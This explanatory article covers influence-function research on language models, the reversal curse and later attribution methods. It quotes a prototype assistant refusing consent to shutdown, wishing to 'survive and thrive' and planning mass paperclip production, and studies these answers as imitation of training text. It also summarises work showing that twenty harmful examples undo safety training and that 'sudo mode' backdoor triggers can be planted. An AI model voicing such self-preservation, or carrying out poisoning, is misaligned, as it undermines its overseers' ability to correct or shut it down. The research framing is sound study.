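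This filter works against the purpose of the study, which was to find out whether models merely repeat text or generalise from passages related only in meaning. It removes passages of the latter kind before anyone can measure their influence. A Java program might well help a model write the same algorithm in Python, yet rank low because it shares few distinctive tokens with the query. The filter also makes queries hard to compare, because a difference between their lists may reflect a real difference in influence or just a different set of matching words.

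The other approach, query batching, avoids the filter. The gradient of a training passage does not depend on the query, so a program can calculate it once and compare it with many queries before discarding it. The program has to keep all the query vectors in memory, and each one is as large as the set of MLP weights, so only a handful would fit without compression. Saving them to disk would not help, since reading a gradient back takes longer than calculating it again.

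The team compressed the query gradients. Each token adds the outer product of two lists of numbers to a layer's gradient, so the gradient for a short query is a low-rank matrix, which can be rebuilt from a few pairs of lists. After multiplication by the inverse of the curvature matrix, the result is no longer exactly low rank, but the team found that it was still close. They kept 32 pairs. For the example layer, that takes 32 × (1,000 + 4,000) = 160,000 numbers rather than 4 million, a 25-fold reduction. On the 52-billion-parameter model, influence scores from the compressed vectors were almost the same as those from the full ones. Hundreds of queries could now fit in memory and be processed in a single pass through the training text.

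To decide how many passages to scan, the team fitted a curve to the highest scores in a sample of unfiltered text and estimated how many they would need to find ten as influential as the top ten from the TF-IDF list. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million, and they scanned at least 10 million. Ten million passages is a thousand times as many as the filter let through, but at 512 tokens each they contain about 5 billion tokens, only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. The team assumed that they had missed some passages more influential than any they found. Calculating the training gradients still took far more computation than any other step in most of their experiments.

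### The test against the PBRF

The team compared these estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the change in the model when it is trained to fit one example slightly better while staying close to its current state. They used this comparison because no one could check the estimates by retraining a large language model without one passage.

On small problems they could calculate the PBRF accurately. They used two numerical datasets, on the strength of concrete and the energy use of buildings, and three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They trained a small MLP on each of the first four and a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each of 10 randomly chosen test examples, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on its loss and measured the correlation between these estimates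 and the PBRF.

They compared influence estimates from EK-FAC, LiSSA and a plain dot product of the query and training-example gradients. The dot product leaves out curvature, which amounts to replacing G with the identity matrix. On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA matched the PBRF more closely than the dot product did, and EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA.

The same ranking held for a language model with 810 million parameters, tested on five queries, including a question about the prime minister of Canada, a sentence about inflation and a request that a chatbot consent to being shut down. This evidence is weaker because the team could not be sure of finding the exact PBRF for a model that large and approximated it with many training steps.

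Over 10 queries, EK-FAC took at most a tenth of the computing time LiSSA did, including the time needed to fit EK-FAC's matrices. This advantage should grow with the number of queries, because EK-FAC does most of its computation once, while LiSSA has to repeat its computation for each query.

The team also compared the passages that EK-FAC and the plain dot product ranked highest out of 100,000, using the 810-million-parameter model. For the inflation query, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of the dot product's top 50. For the shutdown query, the dot product's top passage was a craft tutorial with no visible connection to the query. EK-FAC's top passage was about the 300 Spartans, and its clearest link to the query was the phrase "as long as possible". These results show that the curvature matrix makes a real difference,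 but shared words are a poor measure of influence, as the team had argued in criticizing TF-IDF.

These tests support the conclusion that EK-FAC can replace LiSSA with much less computation and little loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence that it works for the team's task of searching for influential passages. That search depends on the extreme top of the ranking, and a sample of 500 random examples rarely includes any from there. For instance, such a sample would include a passage from the top 0.01% only about one time in twenty. A method could correlate well with the PBRF on ordinary passages and still misidentify the most influential ones.

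The comparison with the PBRF also stopped at 810 million parameters, but the team drew its most striking conclusions from the 52-billion-parameter model. It tested the additional step of splitting A and S only on the smaller model, where the correlation fell slightly.

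## What the 2023 influence study found in Anthropic's language models

A model that solves a word problem might be stitching together sentences from its training text or applying something more general it learned, and you can't tell which from its answer alone. Grosse, Bae, Anil and their colleagues looked for evidence in the training passages that most influenced the answer.

*Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* covers four models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic built them for research, and they are distinct from its commercial Claude models. For each query, the team ranked 512-token training passages by their estimated influence. Some queries complete a sentence with a fact, such as what water is composed of. Others ask for computer code, a solution to a math problem or a translation into Mandarin. Many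 came from conversations with an early prototype of Claude, including a few in which it had responded like an AI with dangerous ambitions.

The influence calculations used four pretrained models, all smaller than the prototype, which Anthropic had fine-tuned. The results can therefore help explain why an answer was available to the model before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant chose that answer over another. Influence patterns also changed so much with model size that the team was unsure how far its conclusions applied to the full-sized assistant.

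The results also cover only the MLP layers and part of the pretraining text. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was far smaller than the leading models of 2023. All four models were private, so researchers elsewhere could not repeat the searches.

### How widely influence is spread

Grosse said in his 2023 talk that the team did not know how influence would be distributed across the corpus. A few passages might account for nearly all the influence on an answer, which would suggest memorization, or every passage might contribute a little. The result fell in between. For most queries, the highest scores followed a power law, in which each doubling of the score makes passages rarer by the same factor. Very influential passages were rare, but there was no sharp break between them and the rest.

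On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If all passages mattered equally, the figure would be 1%. The team called this a very crude measure because it ignores negative influence. Many passages may raise or lower a probability roughly at random, and these effects would largely cancel out. Counting only the increases inflates the total, so the top passages may matter more than the percentages suggest.

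An influence score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the passage to the training set would raise the logarithm of the completion's probability by 1, which multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7. A score of 0.1 corresponds to multiplying it by about 1.1. The team plotted the scores for eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model. No passage scored above 1 for any of them, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

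Suppose that training raised the log-probability of some completion by 20 in total. If each contributing passage scored 0.1, it would take 200 of them to produce that increase. The team argued similarly that the completions contained much more information than any one passage could have supplied, so the model must have learned them from many passages together.

### The shutdown query

The most influential passages for one conversation changed with model size. In that conversation, a user told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. "I do not consent to being shut down," it replied, adding that it enjoyed living and learning and would like to continue as long as possible. Grosse did not think the model could prevent a shutdown. He cared about the answer because a model continues from what it has already written, so a stated wish to survive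 could affect its later reasoning and, if it can act, its actions.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of tokens with the conversation but had little or no connection to its meaning. One about Anglican churches in America after the Revolution included the word "existing", and another about a coalition crisis in Israel included "continue existing".

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. The computer HAL counts down to the ignition of a spacecraft's engines while the crew prepare to leave HAL behind. It says it is sorry they cannot stay, and one of the crew suspects that it is lonely. Grosse pointed out that HAL is not resisting a shutdown in this scene. The second passage, which does not involve AI, describes a man dying of thirst in a desert, too weak to crawl away from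 a snake. In a separate search of passages chosen for the words they shared with the conversation, the top result was an account of chronic illness written as a quarrel between parts of the body. These passages have few words in common with the conversation, but they all concern a wish to stay alive or to keep company before a parting.

People are good at finding a common theme after the fact, so the team also hired crowdworkers through Surge AI. The crowdworkers, who knew nothing about the experiment, read seven of the queries with their top passages and described how the passages related to the queries. They found most of the passages relevant. However, they saw only passages that the method had ranked highly, so it is unclear how often they would have found a connection with a random passage.

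### Other signs of abstraction in larger models

The same change appeared in queries about other subjects. The table compares passages the team printed for its smallest and largest models, with influence scores in brackets.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A deal that trades some harmlessness for more helpfulness | Complaint about online misinformation that shares the phrase "race to the bottom" (0.681) | Article on designing the objectives of AI agents (0.126) |
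| Word problem about selling clips | Court case about clips on an elevator cable (0.411) | Worked arithmetic about average numbers of friends (0.081) |
| Python search algorithm with meaningless variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C (0.149) | The same algorithm in Java (0.015) |
| Joke answer naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions (2.570) | Satire about Brexit on a Scottish island (0.096) |
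| Plan for making many paperclips | The word "paper" repeated hundreds of times (0.910) | Article on self-aware AI that hides its abilities (0.075) |

The larger model's score is lower in every row. This could be because learning in larger models is spread over more text, although scores from models of different sizes may not be strictly comparable. Simple facts were an exception to the overall pattern. When the query was a sentence about how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer.

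The printed passages make the contrast between model sizes look somewhat clearer than it was. In the right-hand column, the passages for the clips, search and paperclip queries ranked second, third and fourth, respectively. Before ranking, the team also excluded passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. It did not know whether they reflected an error in the algorithm or a real pattern of influence. The filter applied to every model size, so it probably did not create the difference between them, but it removed much of the evidence that would have made that difference less clear.

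The test of *cross-lingual* influence, the effect of text in one language on answers in another, was easier to interpret. The team took the ten most influential English passages for each of two queries, the shutdown query and the sentence about water. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same passages influenced the translations. The passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Grosse said that in the 52-billion-parameter model it was as strong as their influence on the English originals. The comparison used only two queries, but shared words could hardly explain the result.

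Averaged over 50 queries and the top 500 passages for each, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, but it was less even for individual queries. Most of the influence was in the upper layers, near the output, for memorized quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for math, code and translation.

To see what each part of the network contributed, the team ranked passages again using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. In one query, the assistant claimed that its goal was to become superintelligent so that it could "survive and thrive". The top passage for the upper layers was a management text about companies that learn fast enough to "survive and thrive". For the middle layers, it was an article about why a machine sent to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch. The lower layers led to a passage about fake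 video that happened to contain the word "superintelligent".

Many earlier studies had calculated influence only in the last layer to save computation. These results suggest that those studies missed the more abstract kinds of influence.

### Memorization and imitation

The team checked whether the assistant was copying its training text by examining the passages that shared the most words with each query, since a copied passage would very probably be among them. Except for queries that targeted memorization, such as famous quotations, the team found no clear case in which the assistant had copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph.

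To check that the method could detect copying, the team chose six famous passages that the assistant could complete and searched the unfiltered training text for influences on them. The top results always contained the exact passage. For the Gettysburg Address and the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, all of the top 100 results contained near-identical text.

The scores from this test also show that low influence does not rule out memorization. The top passage for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, enough to raise the completion's probability by about 57%. The top passage for the *Anna Karenina* line scored only 0.009, although the model had clearly memorized the quotation, probably because the line appears so often in the training text that one more copy makes little difference. The spread of influence over many passages is therefore weak evidence against copying, and the absence of matching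 sentences among the top passages is stronger evidence. The team acknowledged that it could have missed subtler memorization.

The shutdown, paperclip and superintelligence answers also raised the question of what a model is doing when it plays a dangerous AI. It could be joining phrases without regard to their meaning, imitating characters from its training text, or planning how to achieve the character's goals. The difference matters a lot for safety, because a model that plans might pursue a goal in situations unlike anything in its training text.

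The evidence favored imitation. For the paperclip and superintelligence queries, the largest model's top passages were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. Many of those for the paperclip query discussed the *paperclip maximizer*, a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. Grosse added that the assistant did not give the same sort of answer when asked for a plan to make staplers, which suggests that the word "paperclips" prompted the original response. None of the top passages contained a near-identical sentence, so the model was imitating their theme rather than their wording.

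The case against planning is weaker, and the team described its own evidence as weak. If the answers came from planning, the team would have expected passages about complex plans to be among the most influential, but it found none. It acknowledged that a general ability to plan might come from a great many passages, none influential enough to stand out. Influence functions also tend to miss large changes during training, so they are badly suited to finding the source of planning if it develops through such changes. The team still preferred imitation as the simpler explanation.

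### The effect of word order

The study's most surprising result concerned word order. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", only the tokens of the name "George Washington" counted toward the score. The top passages all contained a phrase like "first President of the United States" followed by the name.

One possible explanation was that this order is more common in the training text. To test this without searching the corpus, the team wrote passages that no model had trained on and used influence functions to calculate how much each would influence a query. They invented a fact that the model could not already know, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and ended the prompt just before his name.

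Rewording the sentence hardly changed its influence, as long as its meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Deleting the name reduced the influence almost to zero. Changing the meaning also reduced it, and unrelated sentences had almost none. When the team put the name first, in a sentence saying that Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia, the influence was much lower but not zero.

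To find the source of the remaining influence, the team removed everything after the name. The words "Zorald Pfaff" alone had as much influence as the full statement, so the reversed sentence made the name slightly more likely in general without teaching the model which office he held. A second invented fact, that a substance called gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium, gave the same result.

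The effect also appeared in translation. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, the top 100 passages consisted mostly of English text followed by its Mandarin translation. When the team swapped the two languages in these passages, their influence fell by at least a factor of ten. On the 52-billion-parameter model, one example passage scored 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so most of the reversed passage's score can be attributed to it. Subtracting 0.020 from both scores gives a rough estimate of the English text's contribution, which was 0.096 when it came first and 0.010 when it came second.

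The team suggested that this happens because a network processes earlier text from the bottom layers upward but works out the details of its next prediction in the top layers. When a sentence begins with "George Washington", training adjusts how the lower layers represent the name. To answer "The first President of the United States was", the model needs the upper layers to produce the name. Each layer has its own parameters, so updating the lower layers does not directly change the upper ones.

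These were all influence estimates, so a full training run might still teach a model to connect the two orders. The team had not trained any network to test this when the paper appeared.

### The reversal curse

Another group ran that experiment at about the same time. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned language models on invented facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of facts always had the name first, and another always had the description first. A third set appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. Each set had 30 facts, each reworded many times. The researchers then asked the models new questions about the facts they had seen in only one order.

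The largest model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, saw some facts in training with a person's description before their name. For these, it gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time and the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. For facts with the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the original order and 0.0% in reverse.

Requiring an exact answer is a strict test, so Berglund and colleagues also checked whether training had made the correct name any more likely than a random one. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs across four model sizes. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one. Using more than ten times as much training text did not help a smaller version of GPT-3 either.

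When a fact was in the prompt, along with a few examples to follow, GPT-3 models of every size could reverse it at least 96% of the time. The failure therefore lies in what models learn from training text, not in a general inability to see that the two statements are equivalent.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but identified the celebrity child from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text gave the names in each order.

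The two studies compensate for each other's weaknesses. Berglund and colleagues actually trained models, but only by fine-tuning them on small sets of invented facts. Grosse's team studied models pretrained on ordinary text, but it relied on approximations and private models, as Berglund and colleagues noted. The groups knew about each other's work, and each thanked a member of the other for comments, but they used completely different methods. Grosse described the fine-tuning experiments as validating what his team had hypothesized from influence scores. By the end of 2023, the finding about word order was the best supported in the influence study.

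Later research has refined the definition of the reversal curse and looked for remedies. The curse is a failure on statements that are also valid in reverse, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that only some statements are. For example, a model that learns that a particular woman is a composer should not always name her when asked "Who is a composer?"

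More data alone does not solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attributed its persistence after trillions of training tokens to Zipf's law, under which a few items appear very often and most appear rarely. A rarely mentioned fact may appear in only one order. They trained the model on each text twice, once forward and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases kept intact.

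The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, correctly answered about 80% of reversed questions on one task. Llama, which learns only to predict the next token, answered none correctly.

The curse was still present in a newer model. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model on facts in one order and tested it on the reverse. With ordinary next-token training, its accuracy was close to zero, even though the training text included many other facts in both orders. The model is small by current standards. The training data of larger models probably includes most well-known facts in both orders, which would hide the problem without removing it.

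The same researchers then put a copy of each training sentence, with some words blanked out, before the complete sentence. The model had to use the later words to recover the missing earlier ones. Its accuracy on reversed facts rose to 45.0% for invented celebrities and 16.7% for comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy stayed at zero if the first name or word in the sentence was never blanked out, apparently because the model has to be trained to predict that word from the rest of the sentence.

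Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity after this training. A fact and its reverse had very different representations, and a simple classifier could not tell from the change in representation between two facts whether they were reverses of each other or unrelated. This suggests that the model had stored the reversed fact separately, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated connection between the two. Separate storage fits the explanation Grosse's team gave in 2023, that learning to recognise a name and learning to produce it change different parts of the network.

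## Criticism, improvement and later use of influence functions

In September 2024, a year after the influence study appeared, four researchers in Singapore (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) argued in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the method mostly fails on language models. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama2 and Mistral, on small datasets built so that they knew in advance which examples should matter for a given answer. They then checked whether influence scores ranked those examples first.

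### The 2024 challenge

One task was to find harmful training data. Fine-tuning Llama2 on 20 examples of answering dangerous requests was enough to undo its safety training, raising the share of harmful requests it complied with from 0.24% to 91%. Adding 230 harmless examples barely changed that figure. Li and colleagues gave the model trained on all 250 examples a harmful request and tried to identify which examples had most influenced its reply.

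Another task was to match a test item to training examples of the same class, such as sentences expressing the same emotion. In the last task, they planted backdoors, in which a trigger phrase like "sudo mode" switches on harmful behavior, and looked for the training examples with the same trigger.

They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They computed influence with LiSSA, with DataInf (a shortcut formula designed for LoRA models) and with a plain product of gradients. For comparison, they used RepSim, which uses no gradients and ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to its representation of the test item. The table gives the percentage of test items for which the top-ranked training example was of the right kind.

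| Test on Llama2 | Gradients only | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, half of the training set | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 8% of the training set | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, five classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammatical changes, ten classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems, ten classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
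| Backdoors, five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

RepSim looks weaker on the other reported measure, the share of relevant examples ranked near the top of the list. With 8% harmful data, it ranked a harmful example first for 96.0% of Mistral's test items, but only 16.1% of the harmful examples appeared in its top 20.

These tests assume that the most influential examples are those of the same kind as the test item. The formula instead estimates the PBRF, which is how the finished model would change if one example counted slightly more. If a model has already learned twenty harmful examples thoroughly, another copy of any of them would change it very little, and a low score would be correct. The opening line of *Anna Karenina* had a low score in the 2023 study for a similar reason. Even so, the scores in the table are too low to be useful for finding poisoned data. However, Li and colleagues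 did not test EK-FAC, the approximation Grosse's team had used.

The first of their three explanations for the failures was approximation error. A LoRA model's Hessian has low rank, meaning that the loss is flat in most directions. Adding the damping constant λ then makes (H + λI)⁻¹ nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, so the curvature correction has almost no effect and the method reduces to a product of gradients. The near-identical scores for LiSSA and plain gradients are consistent with this explanation.

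However, the argument describes the matrix as a whole, and an influence score uses only some of its directions. With λ = 0.1, the formula multiplies a direction of curvature 0.001 by 9.9, close to the 10 that damping alone would give, and a direction of curvature 1 by 0.91. In the Gauss-Newton version, the gradient of a training example lies entirely within the curved directions, because the example contributes curvature there. Whether the correction matters therefore depends on how large those curvatures are relative to λ. Li and colleagues illustrated their point with simulated random matrices, which don't show how large the curvatures are in a trained model.

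LiSSA may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues later pointed out that public versions start from the query's gradient, so stopping too early gives a result close to the plain product of the gradients. If damping did outweigh the curvature, the formula would describe a model kept so close to its existing parameters that the rest of the training data hardly affected the result.

Li and colleagues' next explanation was uncertain convergence. When they recomputed the scores at successive points in fine-tuning, the accuracy was poor and unstable. The PBRF does not need convergence, but it describes only the point when training stopped, not how much an example mattered when the model was first trained on it.

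They thought the most fundamental explanation was that changes in parameters do not correspond to changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the harmless data barely changed its compliance with harmful requests, while the harmful data raised it by 91 percentage points.

This is a good objection to measuring influence by the size of a parameter change, but influence functions don't do that. They multiply the change by the gradient of the chosen output, so two changes of equal size can receive very different scores. A narrower version of the objection is stronger, because the usual output is the probability of one particular reply, and a training example could affect that probability without much affecting how often the model complies with harmful requests in general.

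### Differentiating through training

The Toronto group had begun to replace the method's assumptions before this critique appeared. In his April 2024 talk, Grosse said influence functions are difficult to use on large networks because Hessians are hard to compute with and the formula doesn't account for the optimizer, the training algorithm that helps determine which of many equally good solutions a network reaches. He proposed treating training data attribution as differentiating through the training procedure.

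This approach is called unrolled differentiation. Suppose the program processes one example at a time with learning rate η, and example z comes up at step k. Giving z slightly more weight changes the parameters at that step in proportion to −ηg, where g is its gradient. Every later step then modifies the change. If the curvature at a later step is H, the step multiplies the change by I − ηH. After the last step, T − 1, the effect on the final parameters is

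−η (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{k+1}) g

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each later step keeps 90% of the change in a direction with curvature 1, so only 0.5% remains after 50 steps. In a direction with curvature 0.01, 95% remains after 50 steps. An example's effect on the parameters therefore fades much faster in high-curvature directions than in low-curvature ones.

Calculating this exactly means keeping the parameters from every step in memory. By 2024, the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had about 300,000 parameters. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, with Grosse as senior author, proposed an approximation called SOURCE that needs only a few saved copies of the model. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient g and average curvature H as constant within each one. For a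 segment of K steps, it uses two quantities:

r = (I − e^(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g

S = e^(−ηKH)

Here r is the change that the example causes during the segment, and S is the fraction of any earlier change that remains after the segment. With two segments, the influence on the final parameters is −(r₂ + S₂r₁). Dividing by the number of training examples gives the effect of one copy, as before.

In a direction with curvature σ, the multiplier in r is (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ. For steep directions this is close to 1/σ, as in the classical formula. For flat directions it levels off at ηK, because a training run of limited length can move the parameters only so far. The damped multiplier 1/(σ + λ) behaves similarly if λ = 1/(ηK). With η = 0.1 and K = 100, λ is 0.1, and the two multipliers are 9.95 and 9.90 at σ = 0.001, and 1.00 and 0.91 at σ = 1. Ordinary influence functions are thus roughly the one-segment case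 of SOURCE. The damping constant, which Grosse's team had set by a rule of thumb, corresponds to the length and learning rate of the training run.

With two segments, SOURCE can handle a model that was pretrained and then fine-tuned. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages, and treat the final model as if it were optimal for all the data at once. SOURCE multiplies the effect of a pretraining example by S₂. With the same η and K in the second stage, almost none of that effect remains where the curvature is 1, while 99% remains where it is 0.001.

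The group tested the method with the *linear datamodeling score*. They drew 100 random subsets of the training data, retrained the network on each one several times, and recorded how its outputs changed. An attribution method predicts each result by adding up the scores it assigns to the examples in the subset. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results, so a perfect method scores 1.

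SOURCE used six saved copies of each model and three segments of training. On single models, it beat EK-FAC influence functions and three other methods in regression, image classification, text classification and language modeling. When the group averaged scores over ten separately trained models, it lost only on one image task. Its advantage was clearest where the classical assumptions fail. In one such test, the group stopped training after three passes through data with 30% random labels. In another, they trained a network on one dataset and then a second, and tried to identify which examples from the first affected the final network. In these settings, SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods even when they used ten.

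All the methods did badly at predicting the effect of removing a single example, which is the effect the classical theory describes. That effect is small compared with the random variation between training runs, so the test is unreliable for single examples. SOURCE repeats the EK-FAC calculation for each saved copy of the model, or for each segment of training in a version that needs less computation. The largest model in the experiments had 120 million parameters, and the largest in the 2023 study was more than 400 times that size.

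### More accurate inverses and cheaper searches

SOURCE and ordinary influence functions both use EK-FAC to approximate the inverse of the curvature matrix. In July 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced ASTRA, which reduces the error in this approximation by repeating LiSSA's steps and applying EK-FAC's approximate inverse to each one. One step would be enough if EK-FAC were exact. The later steps correct its remaining error.

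In the earlier example with a curvature of 0.02, LiSSA needed about 1,000 steps to get close to the correct answer, 50. If EK-FAC misjudged the curvature as 0.025, its own answer would be 40. ASTRA would start from that 40 and, with full-sized steps, move to 48, 49.6 and 49.92. On real networks, ASTRA took smaller steps because each one used only a random batch of data, and it usually settled in fewer than 200 steps.

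Using ASTRA inside influence functions gave datamodeling scores of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several models. The improvement was greatest for a convolutional image network, a type for which EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions. The averaged score for that network rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. ASTRA also improved SOURCE. The language model in these tests was GPT-2, which the group had to fine-tune 1,000 times to measure the actual effects of retraining.

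Hong (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, reached the same conclusion in a controlled classification experiment, where better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. This partly supports Li and colleagues, since approximation error was holding the method back, but it counts against their pessimism about correcting that error.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the Hessian by sampling many parameter settings near the trained ones. It reports that this method is as accurate as the best classical methods and can handle models with billions of parameters.

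A better inverse does not reduce the computation that the training gradients require, and *LoRIF* (2026) treats these gradients as a separate bottleneck for running many searches. One solution is to project the gradients onto far fewer dimensions and store the result, as in LoGra, a 2024 method that Bae and Grosse helped develop. But projection may discard the flat directions that accurate estimates depend on.

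Another way to reduce computation is to calculate influence for only some of the layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested the effect. EK-FAC's estimates scored 0.612 for quality when it covered all the layers it could, and 0.523 when it covered only the MLP layers, as in the 2023 study. The restricted version also took about a quarter less time to compare each query with the training data. The restriction probably made the 2023 results less accurate, but not useless.

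*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead calculates the exact derivative of a full training run by working backwards through it. The starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed, so training has no randomness. The method therefore estimates how this particular model would have behaved with different data, rather than how a newly trained model would behave on average. For one query on a small image dataset, this takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one processor. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, EK-FAC is 20 to 100 times slower in that case, but MAGIC has to go through the whole training run again for every query.

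*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which develops a compressed variant of MAGIC, describes MAGIC's predictions of the effect of removing training data as near-perfect. MAGIC needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes, which many procedures do not. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that MAGIC's validity depended on the training recipe, and that over a full run one of the quantities it carries backwards through training grew too large for the computer to represent.

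### Which method leads

Two studies from late 2026 tested data attribution on language models in settings where the researchers controlled the correct attribution. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, which it could have learned only from the researchers' own documents. They then tested whether each method could identify the documents behind a given answer.

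When each fact was taught by a single document, EK-FAC found 70% of those documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found 45%, while TRAK, a popular method that compresses gradients, fell from about 90% to under 10%. No other gradient method, including SOURCE, got above 35% on the 50-document test. RepSim, which had scored best on almost every test in 2024, did badly with both one and 50 documents per fact, which suggests that its earlier success depended on how easily the model's representations separated the categories in those tests. BM25, a keyword search, did well because the invented names were distinctive.

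Yu and colleagues traced much of the gradient methods' trouble to the loss function. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of the loss for that token shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. The gradient of the log-odds has the same direction but doesn't shrink this way, so at p = 0.99 the loss gradient is only a hundredth as large. The tokens that state a fact are often the ones the model has learned best, so their signal is lost among the others. Switching to log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the plain gradient product from 1% to 100% in one setting.

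The log-odds version is better at finding where a fact came from, but it changes what the scores mean. Under the loss that actually trained the model, a well-learned token has little effect at the end of training. The PBRF correctly reflects this, while the log-odds scores no longer describe effects under that loss. Yu and colleagues tested both versions on an existing benchmark by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest cut the model's accuracy by 30% when the scores used the ordinary loss and by 46% when they used log-odds, the largest drop in the test.

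Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They then removed every sentence they could find with a given property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained again. If the second model failed to learn the pattern, the removed sentences must have taught it to the first model. They then checked how many of the top ten influence results for a query were among the removed sentences. Up to 86% were for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% were for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", which keyword search found every time.

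Many of the other results were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn reflexives without containing one. For facts, at most 35% of the top results mentioned both things the fact connects, and most of the rest mentioned only one. The experiment was a weak test for facts, because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on them by less than four percentage points, which left little for any method to find. Each training was run only once, and the version of influence tested rescaled all gradients to equal length, which Grosse's did not.

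K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods tested on every grammatical pattern, while TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, was slightly better on facts. The eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC had no clear benefit. Earlier, in *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods for choosing training data, filtering toxic text and tracing facts, and found that none was best overall.

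| Test | Strongest method |
|---|---|
| Predicting the average result of retraining on random subsets | ASTRA, with influence functions or SOURCE, in most settings; largest language model tested was GPT-2 |
| Predicting how one particular training run would have differed | MAGIC, if training is smooth enough |
| Loss of accuracy after removing top-ranked documents | EK-FAC with log-odds |
| Finding examples of a grammatical pattern | K-FAC overall, though keyword search won on reflexives |
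| Finding sentences that support a fact | TrackStar, with K-FAC close behind |

The methods that best predict the results of retraining have so far been shown to work only on fairly small models. For a large language model, EK-FAC and closely related methods remain the safest choice, with a keyword search as a check.

### Uses on real questions

In the largest published application after 2023, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to study reasoning in two models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million pretraining documents and used 100,000 to estimate the curvature. The most influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer. Those for reasoning questions usually showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code, without containing the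 answer itself.

This fits the 2023 finding that larger models draw on passages related in meaning, and extends it to other models. Ruis and colleagues also confirmed that their scores identified examples that mattered on a smaller reading-comprehension task, by removing examples and retraining five times with the data in different orders. They could not do this for the 35-billion-parameter model, so the central result still depends on the approximation. Sindlinger and colleagues note that supporting documents for factual questions reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

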